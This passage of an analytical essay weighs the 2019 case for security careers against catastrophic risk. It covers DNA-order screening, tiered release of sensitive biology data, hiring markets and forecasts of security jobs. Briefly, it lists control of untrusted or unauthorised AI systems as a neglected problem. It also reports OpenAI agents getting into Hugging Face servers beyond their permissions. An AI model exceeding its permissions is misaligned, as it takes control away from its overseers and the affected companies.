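The length of the delay also matters less than whether it gives defenders time to fix the weakness. In computing, a company can often patch a flaw within months of learning about it, and publicity can push it to hurry. Biology offers fewer fixes, as Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist who had commented on drafts of the 2019 post, argued in an October 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours. He compared living things to insecure hardware that nobody can replace, and said he would not bet on vaccines arriving fast enough. He preferred physical defences, such as powered respirators that filter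 out at least 99.97% of particles. If Esvelt is right, publishing a new way to harm people gives defenders little they can act on quickly, and Schneier's case for openness is much weaker in biology than in computer security.

### What past disclosures show

Seven months before the post, Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) had offered a way to decide between the two positions. In *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, they argued that the danger of a fact depends on who might misuse it. If the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, sharing an easily discovered danger adds little risk, because they probably know it already or soon will. If the attackers are many and unskilled, most of them may never make even an easy discovery. Schneier's few weeks could therefore be right for a government laboratory, while Wiblin's several years could be right for a small group.

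The 2019 case focused mainly on threats from states, which fits biological research poorly because the governments best able to break into a researcher's laptop are also best able to work out what is on it for themselves. Small groups would learn more from the laptop, but few could break into a well-defended one, and they can read whatever researchers publish. For stopping small groups, the decision about what to publish probably matters more than network security.

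An important exception is information that nobody can discover in a laboratory, such as which vaccines a country has too few of or which pathogens its monitoring would miss. A state would have to steal this information, so the case for a security officer is strongest here. Zabel and Muehlhauser's own example, a researcher who notes the gaps in existing countermeasures, partly fits this exception.

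History also counts against Schneier's belief that attackers already have the ideas. According to Lewis and colleagues, American worry about bioterrorism prompted al-Qaeda to start its own biological programme, and Japan inferred from the interwar ban on biological weapons that Western powers thought them useful. In both cases, the defenders' concern gave attackers useful information. But al-Qaeda never carried out a biological attack, which fits Schneier's other claim, that execution is hard.

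Lewis and colleagues examined three disputes over publication:

- In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice reported a modified mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. Critics feared that someone might do the same to smallpox, a related virus. Others said the paper did a service, because it showed that vaccines alone were not enough and led to work on drugs.
- In 2011, two teams made an avian flu virus more contagious in a mammal. An American advisory board recommended against publishing, and a moratorium on such research followed. Supporters of publication said that people monitoring wild viruses needed to know which changes to look for.
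- In 2013, scientists who thought they had found a new type of botulinum toxin withheld its genetic sequence because no antitoxin worked against it. When other laboratories eventually tested the organism, their results contradicted that finding. Secrecy had kept out the people who could have corrected the mistake.

The toxin case is good evidence for Schneier's warning that secrecy stops the wrong people from thinking. The mousepox and flu cases are harder to judge, and the disagreement over them was largely unresolved in 2018. They do show that imposing secrecy late can backfire, because a public row over whether to release a finding draws attention to it. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommended deciding before an experiment starts whether to publish its results, and looking for options between full publication and silence, such as checking who gets access. They were less dismissive of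 obscurity than Schneier, writing that it "may be unreliable, but its opposite may be even worse."

Scientists also have career reasons to publish. Esvelt told 80,000 Hours that warning of a possible danger starts a controversy, and editors at a leading journal will then want the experiment that settles it. That experiment can confirm a vague idea, making it much more useful to an attacker than the plots in Schneier's contest.

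In *Biosecurity in an age of open science*, Smith and Sandbrink (2022) warned that freely shared code, data and protocols could add to the risk from a small, dangerous part of biology. They suggested repositories that control access to such material. Over the next few years, several groups built or proposed roughly similar systems, most of which borrowed from computer security.

### Checking DNA orders in secret

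A commenter under the 2019 post had suggested that people with security skills could instead protect the machines that make DNA to order and the checks on what customers may buy. The commenter thought this work could be "super important", would need political as well as technical skill, and would not be done by default until something went wrong. This suggestion proved a better guide to where security people would find work in biology than the post's focus on documents.

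Laboratories routinely order custom DNA from commercial suppliers, and many suppliers check the orders against lists of dangerous organisms. The checks involve two secrets. Customers do not want outsiders to see their orders, which may be trade secrets, and a full list of hazards could itself be a guide for attackers. SecureDNA, a free system launched in late 2022, tries to compare the orders with the list while revealing neither. Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, described how it works:

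1. The supplier's software cuts an order into short stretches and disguises each one with a random number.
2. It sends the disguised stretches to several key servers. Each server holds one share of a secret key, and in the standard example any three of five servers can apply the key together. None of them sees the DNA or the whole key.
3. The software removes the random disguise. What remains is a code that nobody could have produced without the key servers.
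4. A database compares that code with the codes of known hazards, which went through the same process, and accepts the order, raises an alert or refuses it.

Laboratories allowed to work on a dangerous organism can attach an electronic exemption, approved by their biosafety officer and confirmed with a physical security key.

Baum and colleagues tested the system on 67 million base pairs, or letters, of DNA from suppliers in the United States, Europe and China. More than 99% of the sequences passed. Every refused gene was closely related to a listed hazard, so none was a random false alarm. The team estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen all the DNA made worldwide for the next five years.

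Esvelt, one of the system's designers, said cryptographers had taught him to assume an adversary who is smarter and richer than he is, works in the future and has already examined his defences. In remarks excerpted by 80,000 Hours, he said many biosecurity specialists were still arguing over whether to require screening at all. After years of working with security experts, he rated his security mindset as that of "a three-year-old toddler". His remarks support the 2019 premise better than anything in the post does, because he is a biologist who needed security experts' help.

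Even SecureDNA had a flaw that only security specialists were likely to find. Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System*, found that the servers did not properly verify who was contacting them, which could have weakened the limits that protect the hazard list. They told the SecureDNA team, which adopted their correction in a later version. They concluded that sound mathematics had not been enough without equally careful engineering.

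The team's reaction partly supports Schneier. It told Sherman and colleagues that hiding the hazard list was not very important, in part because public documents already describe most known hazards. It cared more about keeping customers' orders private, so that suppliers would adopt the system. Sherman and colleagues still considered the list worth protecting, and the team agreed that secrecy mattered for the relatively few new hazards that are not yet widely known. If so, there are far fewer biological secrets to keep than the 2019 post might suggest.

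The larger obstacle was getting everyone to screen. Members of an industry group that screens voluntarily accounted for an estimated 80% of the world's DNA synthesis, according to Baum and colleagues. Sherman and colleagues knew of no law that required screening. In June 2026 Microsoft still described screening as largely voluntary and uneven, according to Digital Watch's *Microsoft urges stronger biosecurity safeguards as AI transforms biotechnology*. Better cryptographers cannot fix that problem, which supports the commenter's point about political skill.

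### Releasing results in tiers

Microsoft had reason to care because its researchers had found a weakness in the screening. In late 2023 they began to study whether AI tools that design proteins could rewrite dangerous ones so that screening software would miss them. They worked entirely on computers, using software to predict which redesigned proteins would probably still work. They sent the sequences to four developers of screening software, whose systems failed to flag hundreds of potentially dangerous ones, according to AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025). After the developers patched them, each system missed only a few percent.

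The researchers followed the practice of computer security, Schneier's own field, where people who find a serious flaw usually tell the software's makers and keep quiet until there is a patch. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes ten months of confidential work with outside partners before the results appeared in *Science* in October 2025. If Schneier's guess of three weeks had been right for this flaw, others would have found it within the first month of that work. Nobody can tell whether anyone did. But the secret only had to last until the patches were in place, and Schneier's objection is much weaker against temporary secrecy.

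Even after the patches, the researchers did not publish everything. Government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts disagreed about how much to release, and some wanted full openness so that others could check and extend the work. Microsoft chose a tiered access system run by a non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Anyone can read the low-risk summaries. Researchers who want the more sensitive data or code must tell IBBIS their name, employer and purpose, pass a review by biosecurity experts and sign an agreement that includes a promise to keep the material confidential. The rules allow IBBIS to release material once it is no longer dangerous, and Microsoft gave it an endowment to fund the scheme indefinitely.

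This is close to the middle way that Lewis and colleagues had asked for. It also leaves a small non-profit holding a collection of sensitive files that a capable state might want, which is the situation Zabel and Muehlhauser had worried about. In January 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* proposed similar tiers for AI tools in biology, with access depending on a tool's risk and on checks of the user.

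### Keeping some data away from AI models

Another proposal is to restrict the data that biological AI models learn from. Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, pointed to two models, ESM3 and Evo 2, whose developers had left out data on certain viruses. Both did worse on tasks involving such viruses. When some of the same researchers gave Evo 2 further training on viruses that infect humans, it improved at those tasks. The result shows that the data affect what a model can do, and that outsiders can undo a developer's precaution if the data are freely available.

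They proposed five levels of control, which would apply only to newly created data:

| Level | Data | Who gets access | Examples of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The vast majority of biological data | Anyone | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and similar organisms | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Users with verified identities | Physical security keys, hidden markers that trace leaks |
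| 3 | Traits that make viruses dangerous to humans | Users with approval for a specific purpose | Secure computing sites, decoy data |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses worse | Users who pass screening in advance | Stricter identity checks at secure sites |

At the secure sites, researchers would bring their software to the data, and only results that had passed a check could leave. Most of these safeguards are standard tools of information security, so the plan would need people who can run them.

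The proposal's scientific basis is less settled. Bloomfield and colleagues assumed that data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour are especially useful for giving a model dangerous abilities, but acknowledged that some models predict such behaviour from genetic sequences alone. If future models generalise well enough from sequences, the levels will need revision. Meanwhile, developers have to guess which data to leave out. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, said there was no expert-backed guidance on which data are risky, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026).

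The case for openness applies here too. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how such rules would have affected the first days of that outbreak, when scientists needed to share data quickly. The proposal would lift the restrictions for pathogens causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That would help only if officials recognised the outbreak early and acted at once. Delay does the most harm in the first weeks, when officials are least sure what they are facing.

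### How many security jobs biology created

These projects show that biology had real uses for security skills, but they say little about how many people it employed. No biosecurity organisation appears to have published a count of its security staff. The available evidence amounts to a few scattered figures:

- Baum and colleagues credited nine people with writing SecureDNA's software. Some of them may have worked on it part-time.
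- IBBIS had at least one technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, who worked on the protein project, according to Microsoft.
- In March 2025, 80,000 Hours had 91 information security jobs among the 825 on its job board, but did not say how many were in biology.

This is consistent with a dozen or so specialised jobs, or perhaps several times that number if organisations don't publicise them, but it is not evidence of a large field. Zabel and Muehlhauser thought most of the demand in 2019 was in AI.

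The known jobs also differ from the one in the post. The people who built SecureDNA mainly wrote software and designed cryptography, whereas the post described an officer who works out which documents a state would want and teaches researchers to protect them. Some biosecurity organisations may well employ such officers, who would have good reason not to publicise what they protect.

Open Philanthropy's funding makes it harder to tell how much the career argument achieved. The organization helped pay for SecureDNA and supported several of the data proposal's authors, directly or through their employers. This work may therefore have grown more because of those grants than because people read the post and changed careers.

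## Why not simply hire security experts from the market?

Banks and hospitals pay security professionals to protect their secrets. If AI companies and biosecurity researchers can do the same, motivated people achieve little by retraining for years. The 2019 case therefore depends on these people adding something that employers can't get by hiring from the market. Zabel and Muehlhauser's main evidence for this was that Open Philanthropy had tried to hire an expert and failed.

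### The failed search

Open Philanthropy began a "preliminary search" for one full-time expert in February 2018 and had not hired anyone 16 months later. It wanted this person to work out which security measures were feasible and how much they would deter attackers, to help grantees adopt them, and to help build a field of specialists in catastrophic risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser gave seven reasons the search was hard. The judgements in the second and third columns are rough and are not Zabel and Muehlhauser's.

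| Why the search was hard | Would more money help? | Would a motivated candidate help? |
|---|---|---|
| It was a "seller's market", so top people took a lot of money and time to attract | Yes | Somewhat |
| Good candidates had attractive offers elsewhere, often to run large teams for six- or seven-figure pay | Somewhat | Yes |
| The job was unusual and would bring less prestige and career capital | Somewhat | Yes |
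| Its duties were varied and fitted no standard job title, which puts off cautious candidates | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Open Philanthropy knew too little about the field to attract and judge candidates well | A little, by buying advice | Later, as an adviser on other hires |
| It was wary of giving a new person access to sensitive information and knowledge of weak points | No | Perhaps |
| Its grantees might feel pressure to work with whoever their funder had hired | No | No |

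The first four reasons describe why Open Philanthropy was unattractive to security experts. Zabel and Muehlhauser did not say what salary was on offer, so it is unclear whether the right person was unavailable or only expensive. An employer that can't find anyone at $200,000 a year might find someone at $1 million.

The other three have more to do with Open Philanthropy's own position. It was a funder that knew little about security, and it wanted one person to see the weak points of several organisations. An AI company hiring for its own systems has no grantees to pressure, its engineers can help interview candidates, and it can offer the large, interesting technical projects that Open Philanthropy was competing against. The failed search is therefore fair evidence about small organisations with unusual needs, but weak evidence about AI companies, where Zabel and Muehlhauser expected most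 of the jobs to be.

I would be a mistake to assume that a motivated candidate settles the worry about access.

 

People who share an employer's fears are not necessarily discreet, and those with strong views about AI may have their own reasons to leak.

### What one more applicant adds

The argument about replaceability can be written as a formula:

expected contribution = chance of getting the job × (value of the newcomer's work − value of what the employer would otherwise have had)

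The last term is the work the next-best hire would have done. If the employer would have hired nobody, it is whatever work would have been done with the post empty.

Suppose, for illustration, that a year's work by an excellent security officer is worth 100 points. A newcomer would reach that standard and has a one-in-five chance of getting the job. At a large AI company, the runner-up would do work worth 90 points:

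0.2 × (100 − 90) = 2 points a year

At a small biosecurity group there is no other suitable candidate, and nobody does the work if the post stays empty:

0.2 × (100 − 0) = 20 points a year

The same person with the same chance of success contributes ten times as much in the second case, purely because the employer's alternative is worse.

Real vacancies usually fall somewhere in between. Existing staff and consultants might do 30 points' worth of the work, which cuts the second figure to 14. If the group would have found someone equally good after 16 months, a newcomer who stays for four years adds only 16 months of work, a third of what they seem to add. Someone who needs three years of training also can't fill a post that is empty today, so a current vacancy is a reason to train only if similar posts will be open later.

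The result can also be negative. Suppose the newcomer's work would be worth only 60 points, but the AI company might prefer them to the 90-point runner-up because the interviewers like their values:

0.2 × (60 − 90) = −6 points a year

Zabel and Muehlhauser require that a newcomer be better than their replacement, which rules this case out, but they compared motivated people only with others of similar experience and talent. Someone starting with no experience faces a harder comparison, with a professional who has ten years of experience but no particular interest in catastrophic risk.

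### Can an employer just explain what it needs?

The commenter who challenged the 2019 post had found hiring security consultants no harder than other hiring, but Open Philanthropy had tried several consultants and been disappointed. Both experiences are plausible in a market short of skilled people. In *Information security*, an undated post on the Effective Altruism Forum, someone who had joined a large consulting company quoted its chief executive as saying "we have way more opportunities than we have people". According to the post, some firms would hire anyone with basic IT knowledge who could take on some of the work. A client can easily hire a consultant from such a firm, but that consultant may not be able to think through an unusual threat.

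The dispute resumed in January 2023, when Jarrah Bloomfield's review of security careers for 80,000 Hours appeared on the Forum. Bloomfield argued that people who understand an organisation's cause can have an outsized impact there compared with another potential hire. He reasoned that standard security advice serves profit and regulation, so someone has to adapt it for an organisation that mainly wants to prevent a particular kind of harm.

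One reader called this claim surprising and crucial to the argument. If it was false, organisations working on AI safety or biosecurity could presumably hire professionals with no interest in the cause. The reader asked whether these organisations could just tell contractors their main concerns and how their needs differed from the norm.

Bloomfield replied that good security is hard to measure and takes a lot of judgement, so contractors easily fall back on what they have always done. He gave two examples:

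- A company with altruistic goals hired contractors to reduce the risk of a breach that could stop it achieving its mission. They wrote security policies of the kind that reassure business customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. Sales were not why the company wanted security, and it had explained its motives clearly.
- Bloomfield talked to the head of security at a large technology company about the harm that could follow if powerful AI leaked from a start-up. One of this person's recommendations was that AI companies buy cyber insurance. Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen language model to brainwash its citizens. The expert agreed, but had first responded that nobody could sue the AI company over that anyway.

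The first example is the better evidence, because the company had tried explaining and it had not worked. Bloomfield found the contractors' confusion understandable, since many companies claim to care more about their mission than money, but few do. But they were contractors on one project, and a permanent employee would have had more time to learn what the company meant. The second example partly supports the sceptical reader, because the expert accepted the point within a single conversation. Bloomfield thought the expert was unused to considering risks beyond the company's survival, not callous. Neither example includes a motivated specialist who did better.

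Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the value of someone's work is their skill multiplied by the share of their effort that goes to the threats that matter. An expert with a skill of 100 who spends half their effort on the wrong threats does work worth 50. A motivated newcomer with a skill of 60 who spends 90% of their effort on the right threats does work worth 54. But if a few weeks of explanation raise the expert's share to 80%, the expert's work is worth 80, well above the newcomer's. So the case for preferring motivation to experience depends on explanations failing, or on no expert being available.

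The reader also concluded from Bloomfield's reply that if the main problem with experts is that they do not understand the mission, a small consultancy could teach organisations to manage and brief their contractors, and relatively few altruists would need to learn security themselves. The reader compared security to mental health, which matters a great deal to people trying to do good, although that does not mean many of them should become psychiatrists.

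Another commenter, who had worked in security for more than six years, partly disagreed, arguing that a consultancy is not responsible for the outcome in the way a head of security is, and that somebody inside the organisation needs the authority to make decisions. This commenter wanted more people who could tell a chief executive that stealing all of the company's intellectual property would currently cost about $100,000, and then choose policies that employees could live with. Jarrah Bloomfield agreed, but replied that such people tend to be senior and the industry has too few of them, while effective altruists tend to be in the early or middle stages of their careers. This is a problem for the 2019 case, because it was aimed mostly at people less senior than those organisations lacked.

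Bloomfield also accepted that contractors could handle specialised technical tasks that need little judgement about the mission, such as installing a security product. He did not think the problem was unique to security, and recalled that someone else had found financial accounting difficult to outsource. If so, the need to understand the mission is a reason for altruists to fill many kinds of support job, not just those in security.

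### Who decides how much security to buy

A better economic reason to doubt that the market will provide enough security is that much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the company. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore buy too little protection, even if it can hire anyone it likes. Bruce Schneier made a related point in remarks republished by 80,000 Hours, where he said his security problems were "much more economic than technical". The technology existed, but companies did not think using it was worth the money.

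This explains why security can be inadequate at a rich company, but it does not show that motivated staff would fix it. The company's leaders set the budget and decide which attackers to plan for. If they ask and pay for defences against a foreign state, a professional with no interest in catastrophic risk can build them. Even a highly motivated employee can't do so without a budget. Bloomfield's review warned that many organisations have security teams mainly to comply with regulations, and that professionals there often realise they are making little difference.

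Motivated employees can still argue for a larger budget. Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky said in a July 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours that the more security people are in demand, the more influence and credibility they will have. A company that would struggle to replace its head of security has to listen when that person objects to a rushed release. An expert who doesn't care about the risk would have the same bargaining power but less reason to use it this way. This is probably the most plausible way for motivation to add something to a job that a professional could otherwise do equally well, though Karnofsky offered no example of it happening.

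### Persuading the experts instead

If senior people are scarce and effective altruists are mostly junior, it may be easier to persuade security experts to care about the cause than to train altruists to be experts, as a commenter under the 2019 post suggested. The commenter still thought it worthwhile for some altruists to try security careers. They had done a little security work, knew many people in the field and had once tried to hire a security officer. They suspected that a career in security was much less likely to make someone good at it than a career in machine learning was, because security people seemed to have a distinctive mindset. They expected this to matter most for broad problems such as biosecurity, where skill at protecting web browsers might not transfer.

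The commenter also said that many security people they knew thought effective altruists were wrong about catastrophic risk, for various reasons. Many of these people had their own worries about disasters, though, such as surveillance helping a totalitarian state entrench itself. If the commenter was right, persuading them might mean changing their minds as well as giving them information they lacked.

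The founder of Mileva Security Labs, an Australian company, took up the proposal again in 2026 in *How do we convince more cybersecurity professionals to care*. The founder, who had worked on AI at the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's counterpart to the NSA, estimated that there are about five million security professionals worldwide. According to the post, few of them work on catastrophic AI risk, mainly because their employers pay them to deal with other problems, such as ransomware and breaches of privacy law. Many are also tired of hearing about AI after a decade of exaggerated claims from security vendors.

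The founder runs a course that employers buy for their security teams, and advertises it in terms of compliance and employability. Participants train a model, build a system around it and see what happens when someone manipulates it. The founder wrote that by the end, participants say they are alarmed about AI safety and that somebody should do something. This account comes from someone who sells the course, and being alarmed at the end of a class is much easier than changing jobs. The founder acknowledged that even convinced professionals struggle to see what to do next, because many of the relevant jobs are in research organisations and do not look like ordinary security work.

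Still, the size of the market makes hiring from it worth trying. If one in 10,000 of those five million professionals changed jobs, that would be 500 people. By one later estimate, about 120 people had done significant work on protecting AI infrastructure from catastrophic risks. Most of the five million would not be suitable, but the same is true of effective altruists, and the professionals already have the skill that takes longer to learn. By 2026, 80,000 Hours had come round to much the same view, and its *AI security* advised that learning about AI is much easier than acquiring security skills quickly.

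### Was it skill or motivation that employers lacked?

In his February 2023 Cold Takes post *Jobs that can help with the most important century*, Karnofsky disagreed that hiring from the existing security industry would solve the key problems. From what he had seen, AI companies had a lot of trouble finding good security staff. He attributed much of this to demand exceeding supply, especially for people who could balance security against the practical needs of a business.

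In the July interview, Karnofsky said he had "never seen such a hiring nightmare" as Open Philanthropy's search. When he asked a security professional to look out for candidates, the professional laughed and said that everybody asked for the same thing and all the good people already had exciting, highly paid jobs. Robert Wiblin found it odd that an established industry could not supply enough people to guard what was probably a few gigabytes of data. Karnofsky said he heard this objection more than any other, and that anyone who had tried to hire for security would know the answer.

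Some of this repeats the 2019 evidence. Karnofsky was describing the same organisation's difficulties, probably in the same search, and he referred readers to his two colleagues' piece in his blog post. His remarks about AI companies add more, because those companies did not share the problems specific to Open Philanthropy as a funder. But he gave no figures, and the richest employers may still be able to hire during a general shortage. Schneier told Wiblin in 2019 that the United States had hundreds of thousands of unfilled security jobs, but that it was "certainly" practical for a company like Google to hire the people it needed.

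Karnofsky accepted that AI might one day become important enough for AI companies to hire all the best people in security, but he thought they were not even close to doing so in 2023. He also argued that they shouldn't wait, because a company cannot get great security overnight by recruiting a great team. It has to build the right habits and culture years in advance.

Most of Karnofsky's evidence is about the supply of skilled people. He added that having people who care about the risks "does seem really valuable", particularly for preparing early, but he didn't describe anyone whose work was better because they cared. Employers who can't find good security engineers need more of them, whether or not those engineers care about the risks.

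A more detailed account of the shortage came from the same funder under its new name. Abbey Chaver, in *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, described what she called a relatively shallow investigation for Coefficient Giving, though not its official position. Chaver published it between November 2025, when the organisation was renamed, and mid-February 2026. She listed the main kinds of security work relevant to catastrophic AI risk, estimated how many people were contributing to each, and picked out five important problems that she considered neglected:

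- keeping model weights and algorithms secret and safe from tampering;
- controlling who can use a model's dangerous abilities;
- verifying what AI data centres are running, without letting anyone tamper with the check;
- getting useful work from AI systems that nobody fully trusts;
- preventing, detecting and responding to AI systems that run without their developer's permission.

She thought other areas, including protecting critical infrastructure and testing how well AI can hack, were important but relatively well supplied with money and people. Her view counts against any general claim that security is neglected. A newcomer who joins one of these areas is more likely to have a good substitute, as in the first worked example.

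Chaver found that work on the five problems was most short of mid-career security engineers who had worked at leading AI companies, large cloud providers or national security agencies. It also lacked people with deep experience of the hardware and systems that run AI, and people who could write technical standards or win over policymakers and companies. This strongly supports the claim that suitable experts are scarce, but they are suitable mostly because of their work history, which a recent graduate lacks, however enthusiastic.

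A comparison with AI safety research supports the same conclusion. MATS Research's *Any recommendation to the juniors on where/how to gain career capital* reported on 23 interviews in late 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that AI safety organisations lacked senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, which kept promising candidates out of the field. These organisations presumably attract many applicants who care about the risks, but they were still short of experienced people.

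Motivation still matters in Chaver's findings, but for a different reason than the one Bloomfield gave. Chaver thought it highly unlikely that anyone outside the AI safety community would work on protecting computer systems from rogue AI. If she was right, motivated people matter because they choose problems that others ignore, even if they are no better at solving them. Without them, a post may stay empty, as in the second worked example. Chaver also wanted to fund AI risk training for security engineers, which would give people with the scarce skills a reason to choose those problems.

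Her finding may already be out of date. Later in 2026, OpenAI's agents got into servers at Hugging Face, which gave ordinary companies a commercial reason to worry about AI systems that exceed their permissions. As more of these companies pay for protection, professionals with no interest in catastrophic risk will take up the work. People motivated by that risk are likely to add most while few employers are willing to pay for the work.

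## How many security jobs were forecast, and how many came?

In 2019, few employers would pay for security work aimed at catastrophic risk. Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that there was demand for about 3 to 15 people with significant security expertise, mostly in AI. They also made two forecasts for June 2029:

- More likely than not, there would be demand for more than 25 security experts in roles focused on reducing catastrophic risk.
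- It was at least "plausible" that there would be demand for more than 75, if projects to build transformative AI grew and cyberattacks on them intensified sharply and became more sophisticated.

By December 2026, with two and a half years to go, demand had passed 25 such roles on all but the strictest definition. Whether it had passed 75 depends heavily on the definition.

### What the forecast commits them to

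The forecast was cautious. Demand would have to grow by only about 5% a year to rise from 15 people to 25 in a decade, or by about 24% a year if it started at 3. "More likely than not" covers any probability above 50%, so the forecast would not have been foolish even if demand had stalled at 20. The figure of 75 is harder to judge, because no outcome can show that something was implausible in 2019.

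Zabel and Muehlhauser attached two conditions to the higher figure, and only one has clearly been met. AI projects have grown enormously, but the public record does not show a sharp escalation in attacks on them. If demand has passed 75, that is probably due more to the companies' growth than to attacks.

Both forecasts concern demand, which includes jobs that employers want to fill but can't. Open Philanthropy's vacancy counted towards the 3 to 15 although nobody had filled it. A field could therefore have demand for 30 experts but employ only 10. Demand also differs from need. A researcher may believe that 200 more people should work on a problem, but that creates no demand until somebody offers to pay them.

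### The worry that there would be too few jobs

One reader of the 2019 post had heard that some people advised against the career and asked why. Muehlhauser recalled that the main concern was how many such high-impact roles there would be over the next couple of decades. He expected fewer than in AI policy, but still a substantial number. He added that few people focused on catastrophic risk, and few of those would suit security work, so there might not be enough even if many of the suitable ones took it up.

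Muehlhauser's comparison with AI policy has held up reasonably well. Zurek (2026), in *What 3,654 job postings tell us about talent needs in AI*, analysed three years of AI safety and security listings from 80,000 Hours' job board, up to March 2026. Staff had tagged 890 of them as needing policy skills and 683 as needing information security. Muehlhauser expected fewer security jobs than policy jobs, though his answer suggests a wider gap than this. The leading AI companies had more listings for security (314) than for policy (90).

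The other half of his answer is harder to check, because nobody seems to have counted the candidates. He was still right to bring them up, because someone choosing a career should care less about the total number of jobs than about how many suitable people want each one. The shortage of experienced engineers that Chaver found suggests this half of his answer was right for them, but it is little evidence about beginners.

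### Counting the people

The best available headcount is Chaver's estimate of about 120 people working on her five neglected problems in AI security. She arrived at it by listing organisations and estimating how many people at each worked on relevant projects:

| Problem | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|
| Keeping model weights and algorithms secret | 30–40 |
| Protecting models from tampering | 30–50 |
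| Controlling who can use dangerous abilities | 2–10 |
| Verifying what AI data centres are running | 20–30 |
| Getting useful work from AI systems nobody fully trusts | 5–15 |
| Stopping AI systems that run without permission | 1–5 |

The table has six rows because Chaver treated secrecy and tampering as one problem in her list of five. The ranges total 88 to 150 people, with a midpoint of 119.

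Many of these people had other duties. Chaver put their combined effort at the equivalent of 40 to 60 full-time workers, so the average contributor spent between a third and a half of their time on the five problems. The full-time figure is the fairer one for a forecast about roles, and it falls between 25 and 75.

The comparison may still make the forecast look more accurate than it was, because not everyone who works on AI security is a security expert. The field as Chaver defines it includes policy researchers and people who write technical standards. For it to include 25 security experts, they would have to make up about 63% of the workers if the true total is 40 full-time workers, or about 42% if it is 60. Those shares seem likely enough, but Chaver did not estimate them.

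An error in the other direction is at least as likely. Chaver wrote that she had probably missed independent and non-public research, and AI companies have good reason not to publish the size of their security teams. Anthropic made a rare exception in May 2024, when it reported in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* that around 8% of its employees were working in "security-adjacent areas" and said it expected the share to grow.

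Turning 8% into a number of people takes some guesswork. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 within a year. At 300 employees, 8% would be 24 people, and at 500 it would be 40. Anthropic alone may therefore have employed about 25 people in security within five years of the post. "Security-adjacent" is a loose term, though, and some of them may have done work that Zabel and Muehlhauser would not have counted.

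### Counting the vacancies

Vacancies are better evidence of demand. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours had 91 security jobs on its board, 11% of the total. Zurek's larger set covers only AI, and 19% of it is security, or about 19 new listings a month. Nearly half of the 645 listings at the leading AI companies were tagged as security, more than were tagged as software engineering or research. Anthropic accounted for about 115.

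These numbers overstate the demand for the kind of person the 2019 post described. Zurek warned that a company may advertise the same job twice, and that the data include some general invitations to express interest. Other errors understate demand, since one advertisement can cover several hires and many jobs never reach the board. *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* reported that most of the AI jobs on the 80,000 Hours job board were for people with one to nine years of experience. The average number of AI jobs listed each month rose from 63 in 2023 to 105 in 2024, and 80,000 Hours thought this was partly because its staff had got better at finding jobs.

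Senior posts were much rarer. Of the 349 leadership roles Zurek found, only 6%, about 21, called for security skills. Open Philanthropy had wanted someone close to that level. Employers often fill senior posts without advertising, so the real number is probably higher.

The listings also show how much work the phrase "focused on reducing catastrophic risk" has to do:

- The SL5 Task Force takes its name from level five, the top of RAND's security scale. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Specialist, Redteaming, Auditing, and Compliance* was a vacancy for someone to help it develop security standards that auditors could check. This is clearly the kind of job the forecast was about.
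- OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* was for a team whose principles include "preparing for future transformative technologies". A bank might advertise much the same job without that phrase.
- The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *IT and Security Specialist* was a post at Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI. The specialist would manage staff access and IT systems. That helps an organisation whose work matters, but so does its accountant.

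Job titles are not a reliable guide either, because companies reorganise. OpenAI's *Security Preparedness Lead, Coding Agents* placed a security job in the company's Preparedness team, which worked on AI threats that could become extremely severe. In 2026 OpenAI split up that team and gave its work on cybersecurity and biology to other groups, according to Calcalist. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* noted that the people who judge whether a model is too dangerous now worked in the teams that ship products. Someone counting jobs by team name would have seen several disappear, even if the same people kept doing the same work.

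### The score so far

The table scores the forecast under three definitions of a relevant role.

| Definition | Demand | Filled posts | More than 25? | More than 75? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Narrow:** a job for a security expert that exists only to reduce catastrophic risk | Scattered vacancies, such as the one at the SL5 Task Force | No count | Unclear | No sign of it |
| **Middle:** work on Chaver's five problems, whatever the employer's other motives | More than the filled posts, since employers were short of people | 40–60 full-time equivalents, or about 120 people | Yes | Only if part-time contributors count in full |
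| **Broad:** any security job at an organisation that matters for catastrophic risk | 91 open listings in March 2025; 683 AI listings over three years | No total; perhaps 24 to 40 at Anthropic in 2024 | Yes | Yes |

The middle definition is probably closest to what Zabel and Muehlhauser meant. They wrote that someone on an AI company's security team could do a lot of good, so they cannot have meant to exclude everyone who works for a for-profit company. But they distinguished such people from ordinary security staff by their attention to states and to the dangers specific to advanced AI, which rules out much of the broad category.

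On that reading, the forecast of 25 jobs came true at least three years early, and the "plausible" 75 is within reach. People who worried in 2019 that there would be almost no jobs were wrong about AI. The worry was more reasonable for biology, where there may be only a dozen or so known jobs.

### Companies that made security a condition

Much of the demand for security staff at AI companies came from commercial interest. Anthropic expected its security staff to grow "as models become more economically valuable to attackers", a reason that would apply to any company with a valuable secret. The more unusual source of demand was a set of rules the companies wrote for themselves.

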